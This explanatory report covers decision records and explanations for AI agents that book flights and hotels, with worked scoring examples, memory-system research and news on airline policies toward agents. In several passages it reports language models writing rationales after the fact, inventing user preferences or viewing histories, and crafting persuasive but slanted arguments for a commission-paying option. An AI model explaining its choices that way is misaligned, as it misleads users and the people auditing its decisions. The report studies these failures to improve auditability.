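# Decision Records for AI Agents: Explaining a Chosen Flight or Hotel by the User's Preferences and History

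## What happens when an agent picks a flight, and what can be recorded?

An AI agent is a language model (a program that reads and writes text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini) connected to tools that let it search, choose and sometimes buy on a user's behalf. An ordinary flight-search site returns a list for the traveller to choose from. An agent takes over some of that choice. It may narrow hundreds of fares to three, or it may select a flight and buy the ticket.

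Companies define "agent" differently. Under United Airlines' ticket contract, an "AI Agent" is any software that finds, researches, books or manages a United offer for a traveller. According to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*, the definition applies even when a person monitors or approves what the software does. This broad definition suits this report because most options are eliminated during the research.

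A user may want to know why an agent chose a particular flight. The agent can reply with a rationale, which is a text that gives reasons for a choice, whether or not those reasons produced it. The agent can write a rationale at any time, even a week after the trip. A decision record is a structured account of the options, the preferences applied and the grounds for the result, saved when the choice is made. Someone has to arrange for the record before the search begins, because fares change and the offers the agent compared may be gone an hour later.

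### Four flights

In an invented example, a user asks an agent for a flight that arrives by 18:00 and costs at most €250. The user prefers not to change planes and says that price matters most. The agent finds four flights.

| Flight | Price | Stops | Lands | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €150 | one | 16:30 | |
| B | €190 | none | 15:10 | same airline as 8 of the user's last 10 trips |
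| C | €230 | none | 13:00 | pays the booking site a commission |
| D | €120 | none | 20:30 | |

The last column is the awkward one because the user mentioned neither an airline nor a commission, yet either could affect the choice. The airline could do so through the agent's memory of past trips, and the commission through the site that supplies the fares.

### From the request to the ticket

The booking starts with the user's request, and the easiest thing to save is its exact wording, with the time and any settings in force, such as a stored home airport. The exact wording matters because a paraphrase can easily turn "avoid a change of planes if possible" into "nonstop only", and someone who later reads only the paraphrase would not learn that A was a legitimate candidate.

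Next the agent turns the user's sentence into search criteria. The flight must land by 18:00 and cost no more than €250. These are hard constraints, which exclude any option that fails them. The user also wants a low price and no change of planes, with price counting for more. These are stated preferences, wishes the user expressed in words or settings, and the agent can still choose a flight that falls short on them. Price is both a limit and a preference, so an agent that keeps only the limit will treat €150 and €230 as equally good.

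The agent may also add an inferred preference, which it draws from past bookings or conversations. Here, the traveller took eight out of ten trips on B's airline, which suggests a preference for that airline. In Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES*, an article most likely from late 2025, Jerry Ma of the AI company Perplexity says its Comet browser remembers users' preferences and interests and learns from what they do on the web. Requirements can also come from a third party. SkyLink, a corporate booking tool in the same article, stays within the employer's travel policy, so it might exclude a flight for a reason the traveller never raised. The agent's software can save what each item on its list is, whether it excludes flights or only counts for or against them, and where it came from.

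Once the agent starts searching, it makes sense to keep an execution log, a time-stamped list of its searches, its tool calls (requests that the model sends to outside programs), the data it received and any purchases. How clean the log is depends on how the agent searches. Some agents query airline and reseller systems directly and receive each reply as data, with the price and flight number in fixed places. Travelport, a company that distributes airline offers to sellers, is building such a connection on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to outside systems. According to Express Computer's *Travelport, Cognizant and Anthropic collaborate to power travel technology*, the aim is to turn a request made in conversation into a confirmed booking with live availability. Other agents operate a browser and click through the pages that a person would use, so the software has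 to save page text or screenshots.

The fare an agent picks can depend heavily on its search, as a test that the travel magazine Afar ran in November 2026 shows. Its reporter asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from any Washington-area airport to Cancún, with set dates and bag rules. The agent clicked through Google Flights for 21 minutes and returned a $767 fare on JetBlue. With the same parameters, Google's AI Mode, a conversational search feature, found a fare $138 cheaper in less than ten seconds. Meta's Muse agent found that lower fare in three minutes. One reporter's trial proves little about which product is better, but someone who has only Gemini's answer can't tell whether the cheaper fare never appeared in its search or appeared and was rejected. Only a log of everything that the search returned would show which happened, so the log has to include the offers that the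 user never sees, along with the sources that failed or that the agent skipped. It should also record defaults. Travel Weekly reported, for example, that flight searches in Comet went through the travel site Expedia unless the user specified otherwise.

The agent next filters the flights and drops D, which is nonstop and the cheapest of the four but lands two and a half hours too late. If t is landing time and p is price, the agent keeps the set {x : t(x) ≤ 18:00 and p(x) ≤ €250}, which here is {A, B, C}. For each flight it drops, the software can save the constraint and the value that failed it. For D, these are a latest arrival of 18:00 and an actual arrival of 20:30. A user who reads this may decide that an evening arrival is fine after all, to save €30 over A or €70 over B, but would have no reason to reconsider if D were left out of the record.

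Of the remaining flights, C is the easiest to assess. It costs €40 more than B and both are nonstop, so C is no better than B on anything the user asked for. C lands two hours and ten minutes earlier, but the user asked only to land by 18:00. If an agent picks C, something outside the request influenced the choice, perhaps the commission or a guess that people like early arrivals.

Choosing between A and B is harder. B costs €40 more but is direct, while A requires a change of planes. The user put price first, which favours A, but never said how much a direct flight is worth, so the choice depends on how the agent weighs the two.

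At this stage, the software can save the values the agent compared, any weights it used, and any other information it saw that the user had not asked about, such as the order of the list, a sponsored tag or the commission on C. Companies have said little publicly about how they make this comparison. James Byers, a group product manager for Google Search, told the trade publication PhocusWire that AI Mode ranks hotels mainly by what the user has asked for and then by "a variety of factors". He added that partners cannot pay for a better position, though Google has not ruled out advertising later. This describes the product in general, and a user who wonders why one hotel ranked above another cannot check it against their own case.

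Suppose the agent chooses B. The decision record is made at this point, and a usable one fits in a few lines. It lists A, B and C with their prices, stops and landing times, and D with the constraint that excluded it. It also lists the preferences the agent applied and where each came from, then names B as the choice and A as the runner-up, with the reasons. The agent may also write a rationale for the user, such as "B is nonstop, well inside the budget and on the airline you usually fly." This rationale is true of B, but it would be equally true if the agent had chosen B because it was listed first.

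Often the user, rather than the agent, makes this last choice. Travel Weekly's reporter searched with Perplexity, picked a Southwest flight and then told the agent, Comet, to book it. Comet selected the fare class and filled in the personal details. The decision record for such a booking would cover how the search results were produced and why the agent chose that fare class.

The agents in these accounts asked for the user's approval before paying. Gemini and Muse did so in Afar's test, and Comet did because the reporter had requested it. The record should include the message or screen that the user approved, with the price and conditions on it, and the user's reply with its time. It should also include whatever else was on the screen, because if the user saw only B, a "yes" shows that B was acceptable but not whether the user would have preferred A at €150.

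The Paypers, a payments news site, describes a live flight booking by Travelport, the travel agent Booked AI, the payment-security firm Basis Theory and Mastercard. Booked AI's agent obtained a live offer from a major international airline through Travelport, and the customer confirmed the flight and fare in the conversation. The agent then paid with a token that stood in for the card number, which the agent never received, and Travelport's and the airline's systems issued the ticket. A Mastercard system called Verifiable Intent tied the payment to the customer's approval, and a mismatch would have stopped the payment. Software can record the amount, the seller, the ticket number, the fare conditions and the link to the approval. These data can show that the customer authorised this flight at this price, but not why the agent suggested it.

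The audit trail consists of the decision record and the execution log, kept so that someone can check them later. A checker needs both. The log shows that four offers came back and that the agent bought B, but not why. A decision record might list only three of the four flights, and without the log nobody could tell.

### How far agents book travel in late 2026

Google's AI Mode lets users book hotels but not flights. *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* (Byers, 2026) announced hotel booking on 27 August for users in the United States, in English. The ten partners include Booking.com, Expedia, Hilton and Marriott. The user finds a hotel in the conversation, chooses a room, reviews details such as the cancellation policy and pays through Google Pay. The hotel or booking platform remains the merchant of record (the seller responsible for the charge) and handles customer service. For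 flights, AI Mode shows fares from more than 300 airlines and travel sites and can track a price, but the user buys the ticket on the airline's site or a booking platform. Byers told PhocusWire that Google was still looking at flight booking for the future.

He also said that partners receive only the data relevant to the booking, not earlier searches or anything from the conversation. This protects privacy but splits the audit trail between companies. A hotel answering a complaint has no record of the original request or of the ranking that led to the booking.

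Some smaller companies do sell flights inside a chat. Mindtrip (2026) said in May that its users could search, book and pay for a flight in one conversation, with fares from the travel-technology company Sabre and checkout through PayPal. The Travelport booking is more recent, and PhocusWire's *United Airlines News* lists a report on it dated 12 November 2026. It was one transaction, so it shows that the parts can work together but gives little evidence of how often people will use them. Trip.com and Mastercard have so far only showcased an agent that buys attraction tickets and other travel extras. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Trip.com pilot agentic commerce for travel* puts the commercial launch in early 2027.

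By contrast, United restricted outside AI agents the day before PhocusWire's report on Travelport. United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) warns that customers who share their login details with outside assistants may expose sensitive information, and that the assistants may make unintended purchases or spend customers' miles. It also says federal rules require a human to acknowledge at check-in that the bags contain no banned substances. In CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, airline analyst Henry Harteveldt pointed to more commercial reasons, saying that United does not want another powerful intermediary and that every search by a bot costs the airline money. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has publicly said much the same about middlemen, so both explanations could be right.

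Search Engine Journal reports that United's website terms require written permission for any agent that searches or buys on its site or app, and that no outside agent has permission yet. Under the contract of carriage, agents may not make or change tickets, and United will cancel the resulting bookings without notice. Travel agencies may not use third-party agents for United flights either. If B had been a United flight, the airline could have cancelled the ticket, and the user's audit trail would have been the best available proof that an agent had booked it. United has not explained how it detects agents.

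Other airlines let agents help with a booking up to the point of payment. On 6 October, Southwest launched a ChatGPT plugin that lets customers search and compare flights before paying on Southwest's own website, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. Delta accepts approved agents if the traveller signs in and completes the purchase directly with the airline, Afar reported.

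Agents appear to book few flights. Travel Noire, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that United has detected relatively few reservations by agents. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that in a week when Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries, agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides. That is fewer than two in a million, but people may use agents to book flights at a different rate than they use them to order meals or taxis.

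For now, the agent decides which fares to look at and which to show the user, and a person usually makes the purchase. A ticket and a card receipt record the purchase, but there is no comparable record of the shortlist unless the agent's developer has chosen to save it.

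## How can a choice be explained by the user's preferences?

To choose between A and B, an agent must assign a value, explicitly or implicitly, to how much the user prefers a direct flight. Decision analysis, a field that studies choices between competing aims, has a standard method for making such choices. It excludes options that break a hard constraint, drops those that another option beats outright, and scores the rest with a sum built from the user's preferences. The terms of the sum show how much each preference contributed to an option's score, so they can be given as the reasons for the choice.

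### Scoring the flights

The first step removes D, which lands too late. *COMPASS* (2025), a set of travel-planning tasks for testing agents, also separates hard constraints from preferences. Agents must stay within limits on budget, occupancy and schedule while doing as well as they can on preferences, such as keeping the cost low or including amenities from a wish list.

In the second step, the agent looks for dominated options. One flight dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute (a feature that counts in the choice, such as price) and better on at least one. B dominates C because C costs more and has no advantage the user asked for. The agent can drop C without deciding whether this user cares more about money or comfort.

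A and B remain, and neither dominates the other. To trade €40 against a change of planes, the agent can use an additive value function, which Dyer and Smith (2022), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, call the standard model in applications. Their example of its use is a study for the US Air Force that compared 43 system concepts on 134 attributes. For a flight x, the function is

U(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

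Each v measures how good the flight is on one attribute, from 0 to 1. Each w is an attribute weight, which measures how much that attribute counts, and the weights add up to 1.

The example compares flights only on price, stops and airline. The price value is (250 − fare)/100, which gives 1 to a fare of €150, the lowest once D is excluded, and 0 to a fare at the €250 limit. The stops value is 1 for a nonstop flight and 0 for a flight with a stop, and the airline value is 1 for the familiar airline and 0 for any other. Suppose the agent sets the weights at 0.5 for price, 0.35 for nonstop and 0.15 for the airline. The user said only that price matters most, so the agent chose the exact numbers. The airline weight is based entirely on past bookings, which can mislead if, for example, an employer chose the flights.

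| | Price | Nonstop | Familiar airline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B minus A | −0.20 | +0.35 | +0.15 | +0.30 |

B wins. The row for C is there only as a check, since B would beat C at any positive weights.

The weights are easy to convert into money, which helps because few people could say whether 0.35 is the right weight for a nonstop flight. The price weight of 0.5, spread over a range of €100, makes each euro worth 0.005 points. At that rate, a nonstop flight is worth €70 and the familiar airline €30. The agent has therefore assumed that this user would pay up to €70 to avoid changing planes, and the user can easily agree or disagree.

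The conversion also shows that a weight means little without the range it covers. Klein (1987), in *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, a thesis proposal that sets out much of the method used here, defines a weight as the importance of an attribute as it moves from its worst value to its best. Suppose the price value were (250 − fare)/250, so that only a free flight scored 1. The same weight of 0.5 would cover €250, and the nonstop flight would be worth €175. An agent could truthfully tell the user that price counts for half in both cases, so a decision record that keeps the weights has to keep the ranges too.

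Adding up the parts is valid only if the attributes are what Klein calls mutually preferentially independent, meaning that the trade-off between any two does not depend on the others. This condition can fail even for a simple booking. A traveller with access to an airline's lounges may not mind a layover with that airline but hate one otherwise, so the value of a nonstop flight depends on the airline. Klein wants developers to check the condition with the people who make the decision. He also notes that additive models are standard in practice, partly because more complicated ones become unworkable with more than a handful of attributes.

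### Why B and not A?

A user who asks why the agent chose B may well be comparing it with the cheaper flight, A. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for choosing one option over a named alternative. With an additive score, subtracting one flight's scores from the other's gives these reasons, as in the last row of the table. B costs €40 more than A, but it avoids a change of planes, which matters more to the user than the €40, and it is on the user's usual airline.

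The earlier rationale for B was that it is "nonstop, well inside the budget and on the airline you usually fly". This presents the fare as a point in B's favour, but the subtraction shows that the fare was the only point against B in the comparison with A.

A further question is how much the user's history mattered. The agent can answer with a counterfactual test, which means changing one input and rerunning the choice. Without the airline term, A stays at 0.50 and B falls to 0.65, so B still wins. The history supplied half of B's lead but did not decide the result. "I chose B because you usually fly with this airline" would mislead the user, while "your past bookings counted in B's favour, but B would have won without them" would be accurate. (To speak of half a lead, the scores must do more than rank the flights correctly. Klein points out that such comparisons need a measurable value function,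 in which the size of a difference also means something.)

The same kind of test works for the weights. Let w be the weight on price, and let the other two share the remainder in their existing ratio of 7 to 3. B has the full value on both of the others, so it collects the whole remainder:

U(B) = 0.6w + (1 − w) and U(A) = w

A and B tie when 1.4w = 1, so A wins only if the price weight w is above about 0.71. The agent used 0.5, a fair margin below that. But the user's statement that price matters most fits equally well with a weight of 0.5, which selects B, and a weight of 0.75, which selects A, so an agent can follow the instruction and still buy the wrong flight.

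At a price weight of 0.71, the nonstop flight and the familiar airline are together worth exactly €40, the difference in fare. So instead of using weights, the agent could ask whether the user would pay €40 more for a nonstop flight on their usual airline. If the answer is no, A is the better choice.

The history does change the choice when the price weight is in a narrow range, from about 0.64 to 0.71. At 0.65, for example, A scores 0.65, and B scores 0.74 with the airline term but 0.635 without it. A user who reads a general notice that an agent "considers your past bookings" therefore can't know whether those bookings changed the result. To find out, the software has to recalculate the scores for that trip without the airline term.

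These explanations are exact only if the software chose the flight by computing the sum. If a language model picked B in some other way and then produced the formula, they would be a rationale written after the choice, and the arithmetic would make them look better founded than they are.

### Turning the sums into sentences

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan wanted physicians to be able to use decision analysis. In *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice* (1988), they found that human analysts could explain its advice intuitively, but a computer could hardly explain it without mathematics, and they developed a program to help.

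Klein began with how people justify their choices. He studied operators at a large computer installation who handled problems such as a huge print job stuck behind a disabled printer. One operator, asked why he would rather wait than install another printer, said "cost!" But when he explained why copying the job to tape was better than waiting, he talked about speed. He cared about both cost and speed throughout, but each time he mentioned only what separated the two options he was comparing.

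Klein proposed a procedure for answering "why?" that imitates this. The program first checks whether the winner dominates the runner-up and, if so, reports that the winner is at least as good on everything. Otherwise, it subtracts the two scores attribute by attribute, as in the table. It then collects the differences in the winner's favour, starting with the largest, until together they outweigh all the differences against it. It mentions those and omits the rest, which Klein calls "icing on the cake".

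In one of his examples, the program recommends moving the print job to the user's own disk instead of printing it on expensive forms. Slower delivery counts 0.15 against this choice. The lower cost counts 0.12 in its favor, which is not enough to outweigh the slower delivery, so the program adds the faster clearing of the queue, which counts 0.08, and gives both advantages in its explanation.

For the flights, the procedure gives only one reason for choosing B, which is that B is nonstop. Price counts 0.20 against B, and the nonstop flight outweighs that alone, at 0.35. A second procedure, for "why not A?", also includes the main disadvantage of B, so its answer is that A is cheaper but B is nonstop. Neither answer mentions the airline, although it supplied half of B's lead. Leaving it out of a short answer is defensible because the airline did not decide the choice. But a user who didn't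 know that the agent reads past bookings would not learn this from either answer, so the decision record has to keep the terms that the explanation leaves out.

Klein made up the program's side of these dialogues, and he warned that he was not yet ready to advocate the methods behind them. His book *Decision-Analytic Intelligent Systems* (2013) describes a later, working program, VIRTUS, which he and colleagues applied to managing a computer complex, evaluating clinical research and choosing between software products. *A framework for explaining decision-theoretic advice* (Klein and Shortliffe, 1995) presented the approach in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

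VIRTUS treats building a preference model as an argument between the user and the machine. The program recommends an option and explains why. A user who finds part of the explanation unconvincing can correct the value behind it, and the program computes a new choice and explanation. This repeats until the user has nothing left to correct. For example, a traveller could read that the agent valued a direct flight at €70, change that to €30 and see what the agent then recommends. With the airline still worth €30, B's extras would be worth €60, which is more than the €40 difference in fare, so the agent would still recommend B.

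VIRTUS shows that a program can produce such explanations, but not whether they work on readers. In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring on Evaluative Argument*, Carenini and Moore devised a way to measure this with real users. The arguments came from a program that Carenini describes in *GEA* as a complete system for generating them. The program represents the reader's preferences as an additive function, much like the one above, and uses it to decide which evidence is strong enough to mention. In *Generating and evaluating evaluative arguments*, Carenini and Moore (2006) report that conciseness significantly influenced how effective an argument was in the experiment. They could only marginally confirm that tailoring an argument to the reader's preferences made it more effective, but they add that other researchers' tests have since given more support for tailoring.

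The result on conciseness is some reason to leave out minor points, as Klein did. But Carenini defines these arguments as attempts to advise or persuade, so an argument is effective if it sways the reader. An agent could write a very effective argument for C by dwelling on its early arrival and leaving out B.

### What if the user has no fixed weights?

The method so far assumes that the user already has preferences for the agent to find. Many psychologists doubt this. *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems* (Pu and Chen, 2008) reports Amos Tversky's view that people have no ready-made ranking to consult and construct their choices in light of the available options. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic raise the same problem for surveys that ask people how much they would pay for an environmental improvement, which they think make unrealistic demands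 on respondents. If they are right, the €70 for a direct flight may not be a fact about the user, and an agent that explains its choice by "your preferences" would be citing something that it partly made up.

Travellers seem to work out what they want as they plan. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed eight travellers and nine professional travel agents. One traveller, planning a trip to Japan, saw a picture of red maple leaves and then looked for places where the autumn colours would last until her visit. Another wanted restaurants suitable for a child, but didn't realise that noise would rule a restaurant out until she read a review describing one of them as the noisiest the reviewer had ever been to. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but Pu and Chen cite user studies in which every participant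 changed at least one initial preference while searching.

The travellers whom Sun and colleagues interviewed also tried Gemini and Tripadvisor in the summer of 2024, so their complaints concern older versions. One said the keywords she entered at the start had determined the whole plan, and wondered whether she would have to begin again if she thought of something else. Another said he had no information about why the tool had picked its places, so he would have to look them all up himself.

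Designers have answered the objection by treating the preferences as provisional. In an example-critiquing interface, the system shows actual options and the user reacts to them, perhaps by asking for a similar but cheaper flight. SmartClient, a travel planner that Pu and Chen describe, displayed up to 30 itineraries at once and added each reaction to a visible list of preferences. The user could revise any preference at any time.

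Such a system needs to show options that bring out preferences the user hasn't thought of. According to Pu and Chen, the first to do this was the Automated Travel Assistant, which Linden, Hanks and Lesh presented in 1997. It suggested extreme options, such as the cheapest or the earliest flight. Pu and Chen object that extreme options put people off. For example, someone who wants good resolution and is shown a camera with four times the usual resolution, weight and price may conclude that good resolution always means a heavy, expensive camera. Pu and Chen recommend showing options that would probably become the best if the user stated one more preference.

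In the example, that describes C, which the scoring method dropped at once. C lands at 13:00, and a user who sees this may realise they want a free afternoon. Once early arrival counts, B no longer dominates C. By the agent's figures, C scores 0.35 points less than B, equivalent to €70, so C would win if landing two hours and ten minutes earlier were worth more than €70 to the user. An agent that deletes dominated flights as soon as it finds them would never show C, so the user would have no chance to say that early arrival matters.

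How many flights should the agent show? Pu and Chen report a result by Faltings and colleagues for scores like the one above. If the user has stated up to d preferences, and the system's estimate of each may be off by a fraction ε in either direction, the display is certain to include the user's best option when it contains

t = ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))ᵈ

options. With three preferences and errors of up to 20%, t is 1.5³, or about 3.4, so four flights are enough. With errors of up to 40% it takes 13. The number does not depend on how many fares the search returned, so a short list can make up for a moderately wrong set of weights even when the agent has found hundreds of flights.

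The tests Pu and Chen describe, several of them their own, favour these designs. Their main measure is accuracy, which in this research usually means whether people would keep their choice after seeing all the options. In one study, 40 volunteers used an interface with or without suggested options, and those with suggestions stated more preferences and chose more accurately. In another, 28 people picked a product and then used a tool to look at alternatives that were better in some respects and worse in others, which raised accuracy by up to 57%. In a third, 36 people compared two ways of exploring such trade-offs. They chose more accurately, with less effort and more confidence, when they composed their own requests than when the system proposed them. The studies were small, and 57% is the best result rather than the typical one, but all three support letting users revise their requests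 after seeing some options.

Critiquing doesn't fully answer the objection, because the options on display also shape people's preferences. C pays the booking site a commission. If the site lists C first and the user then decides they like early arrivals, the new preference is real, but the site helped create it. A decision record can at least make this influence visible if it includes when the user added each preference and what was on the screen at the time.

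Weights can still be used despite this objection. Gregory and colleagues, who stress that people construct their preferences, propose helping them do so with the same multiattribute methods, which break a hard question into smaller ones. Sun and colleagues suggest a similar approach for travel software, which would show each constraint and preference as an item the user can mark as strict or negotiable, and would update the plan at once when the user changes one. With such a tool, the €70 for a direct flight would start as the agent's guess, and the user could change it before the agent paid for the ticket.

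## Where do the cited preferences and history come from?

When an agent explains a choice with "because you prefer this airline", that claim about the user has one of four sources. The user may have stated the preference in this request or earlier, the agent may have inferred it from what the user did, or the language model may have invented it while writing the explanation.

The flight example has all four. The 18:00 limit and the importance of price come from the request. The user provided the home airport earlier, by saving it in the settings last year. The agent inferred from past bookings that the user likes B's airline. If it had picked C and explained that "you like to have the afternoon free", it would have invented the preference, since the user never mentioned afternoons. The agent could introduce any of these with "because you prefer", so the user can't tell from that wording whether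 it is quoting them or guessing.

A system can misinterpret even a preference the user states in the current request. Sun and colleagues interviewed a traveller who selected "nature" as an interest on Tripadvisor, but none of the suggestions matched what he meant. He suspected that the site counted beaches as nature. He also criticised an AI-generated itinerary that included four museum visits in three days, when he had expressed only a general interest in museums. Explaining those visits with "Because you like museums" would have cited an interest he did express, but greatly exaggerated it.

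Inferring a preference from behaviour is riskier because the same history can support opposite conclusions. Two other travellers in these interviews were returning to cities they had visited before, but one wanted to go back to familiar places and the other wanted to avoid them. Professional travel agents handle this by asking. One said she always asks new clients about a memorable experience from a past trip, and when some described a unique meal in Paris, she concluded that food mattered to them.

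Software often has to infer preferences because people rarely tell a chatbot what they like. For example, a user may ask for help with an email that happens to reveal what they eat. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests models on such indirect evidence, using 1,000 simulated users and more than 20,000 preferences. OpenAI's models of that time, up to GPT-5, gave the correctly personalised answer in 37% to 48% of cases, while guessing on the multiple-choice version would have scored 25%. They did worse when a preference had changed, belonged to someone else, or went against the stereotype for that kind of person. The last result suggests that some inferred preferences are assumptions about people like the user.

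### How an agent's memory works

A language model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Memory is separate software that stores text about the user and adds some of it to the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. It usually works in four steps.

After a conversation, a model extracts short facts, such as "booked a flight with airline X on 3 May", and the software stores them. If the flight was a present for the user's sister, the fact is true but reveals nothing about the user's own taste. Jiang and colleagues add that chatbots can take hypothetical examples, or messages that someone else wrote, as evidence about the user.

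The system then summarises its notes, because they would otherwise keep growing. It condenses eight bookings into "prefers airline X", and may lose the dates, the number of trips and the name of whoever paid. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, point out that a system which overwrites or deletes old entries can no longer distinguish a preference that changed from one that the user withdrew. A system that never updates its entries keeps contradictory ones without marking which is current.

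When a new request arrives, the software retrieves the memories that most resemble it. *Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) illustrates the weakness of this method with an invented hotel booking. The user doesn't mention in the request that they use a wheelchair, so the software retrieves only the memories that match the request, and the agent books a hotel that the user can't use.

Finally, the model applies what it has received. It may fail to use a relevant preference or use one where it doesn't belong, such as by applying a business travel habit to a family holiday.

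An error in the first two steps is hard to catch from the explanation. If the summary contains only "prefers airline X", an explanation that cites it matches the model's memory but may still be wrong about the user.

### Does the preference reach the agent, and does the agent follow it?

Chen and Paracha tested retrieval and application separately on PrefEval, a set of 1,000 test conversations. In each, the user states a preference, ten filler turns follow, and the user then makes a request that the preference should affect. Their memory system, Leto, keeps every conversation and writes a short profile of the user that it adds to the context for every request.

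With the memory system Leto, the preference reached the agent in 84% of cases, and the agent followed it in 64% of those. With the six other memory systems, the preference reached the agent in 12% to 69% of cases, and the agent followed it in 32% to 56% of those. The 84% is an estimate, because Chen and Paracha counted a preference as present if at least 40% of its content words appeared in the context. Overall, the agent with Leto followed 60.5% of the preferences. Multiplying 84% by 64% gives only 54%, so the word matching probably missed some preferences that the profile had paraphrased.

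When the agent had the entire history in its context instead, the preference was always there, but the agent followed it in only 3.3% of cases. This condition used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current models probably do much better. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's "preference adherence" was 71.3% in 2026, up from 55.3% a year earlier, which still leaves more than a quarter of cases where it did not adhere. So finding "prefers nonstop flights" in an agent's memory is weak evidence that this preference led it to choose B.

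Lu and colleagues trained a model to write each memory as a record with four fields: the claim, the evidence for it, the scope in which it applies, and its status. The status can be active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. They then wrote 90 short tests on ten topics, changing one element of the user's history at a time while keeping the question and its four possible answers the same. Agents running on Qwen and DeepSeek models received the question and the records but not the original history.

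Whenever a preference simply applied, the agents answered all ten questions correctly. The harder cases, again out of ten, came out as follows.

| What the history contained | Qwen, full records | DeepSeek, full records | Qwen, plain notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest purchase was a gift | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The preference holds only with a partner, and the user is alone | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| The user withdrew the preference | 1 | 2 | 0 |
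| A later preference replaced it | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The gift test was poorly suited to showing whether agents mistake gifts for the user's own taste, so its result is less alarming than it looks. In one history, the user says they have got into jasmine tea, later buys some as a birthday present for a sister, and then asks what to pick up for themselves. The answer key requires something new, although suggesting jasmine tea to someone who has said they like it seems reasonable. Lu and colleagues checked by hand and found that all ten records mentioned that the purchase was a gift. How often agents mistake gifts for the user's own taste is still unknown.

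The result for withdrawn preferences is more worrying. The full records marked the withdrawal in all ten cases, but the agents answered correctly only once or twice. On scope, the two agents scored ten and two with the same kind of records, so how much a correct record helps may depend on the model. Ten questions per case are too few for precise rates, but these failures did occur in the last step, after the memory had been written correctly.

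A larger test, VitaBench 2.0, supports the same conclusion. It has 771 tasks in delivery, local services and online travel. Lu and colleagues gave the Qwen agent a correct profile of each user and let it try every task four times. It succeeded at least once on 59% of the tasks and all four times on only 12%. The request and the profile were the same each time, so "because of your profile" can't fully explain what the agent did on any one attempt.

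An agent may also apply preferences learned at work to a user's private life. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how people want to be assisted, for example whether an agent should ask before it acts. Four simulated users, modelled on television characters, each went through 99 sessions set over four months. They never stated their preferences and only reacted to what the agent did. In 18 of 56 cases, a user wanted one thing at work and another in private. Memory systems that retrieved past entries did no better than no memory. A system that kept its notes in files chose more accurately, but it applied preferences outside the context they came from. Such an agent might learn that it can book business trips without asking, and then book a holiday without asking too.

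### Invented history

A model with no information about the user may still write an explanation that refers to the user's past. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain film recommendations made by a separate program. They used 18 versions of the prompt, some of which included the films the user had watched, the path by which the program reached its recommendation, or both. Two of the researchers checked ten explanations from each version and agreed on all 180.

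When the prompt contained both the viewing history and the program's path, the model used the path and systematically ignored the rest of the history. It made up a viewing history or a favourite genre when the prompt contained nothing about the user's preferences. A larger and a smaller model behaved the same way.

The second fault produces "you like to have the afternoon free". A model told to explain a choice to a user gives a reason about that user, even if it has to invent one. Giving it the user's history does not reliably prevent this. In Chen and Paracha's PrefEval results, 24.2% of responses with no memory were hallucinations, the error category that covers invented preferences, compared with 31.0% with the full history and 18.8% with Leto.

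Readers are poor at noticing when an explanation doesn't give the real reason for a choice. Wardatzky and colleagues had 216 people rate explanations from five of the prompt versions. The version with the highest average rating, 3.63 out of 5, included neither the history nor the path in its prompt, so the model had no information about why the program chose the film. The version based only on the path, the program's actual route to the film, had the lowest average, 3.12. Its explanations were also the shortest, and people generally rated longer ones higher, so length may account for part of the gap. The participants were judging explanations written for other people. A traveller reading about their own preferences would notice a false "your usual airline", but might well accept a false "you tend to prefer earlier arrivals".

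Software can catch many invented preferences before the user sees them. If every preference in the explanation has to point to a stored item, such as a sentence in the request or a list of bookings, the software can reject any that doesn't. It would still have to check that the item supports the stated preference.

### Profiles that users can read and correct

Researchers proposed a remedy long before agents had memories of this kind. The computer scientist Judy Kay calls a user model scrutable if people can see what it records about them and why, and can correct it. In 2022, Filip Radlinski and colleagues argued that recommender systems could describe a user's tastes in ordinary language, which people can read and edit more easily than the numbers they normally store.

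A readable profile need not make an agent less accurate. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to keep a single text about each user, capped at about 2,000 tokens (word fragments, the units in which models read text). The model goes through the history in chunks and rewrites the text after each one:

Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁)

Here C is the new chunk, M is the memory and f is the language model. With this memory, the model answered 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 53% for a small model trained to read the full history of 32,000 tokens.

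In this formula, each version of the memory depends only on the previous version and the new chunk, so if one update drops a date or source, later updates cannot recover it from the old conversations. The user could then read "prefers airline X" and object to it, but could not find out which trips it came from.

Other designs link stored facts to the messages they came from. Leto stores each extracted fact as a pointer to its source messages, so the agent receives the original wording. HabitusMem's records cite messages by number. In one of Lu and colleagues' cases, a user asks an agent to buy dog food without naming a product. The agent takes the brand, flavour, bag size and address from records that each list their source messages. The shop has no chicken flavour, so the agent buys beef, which another record shows the user had already put in the cart.

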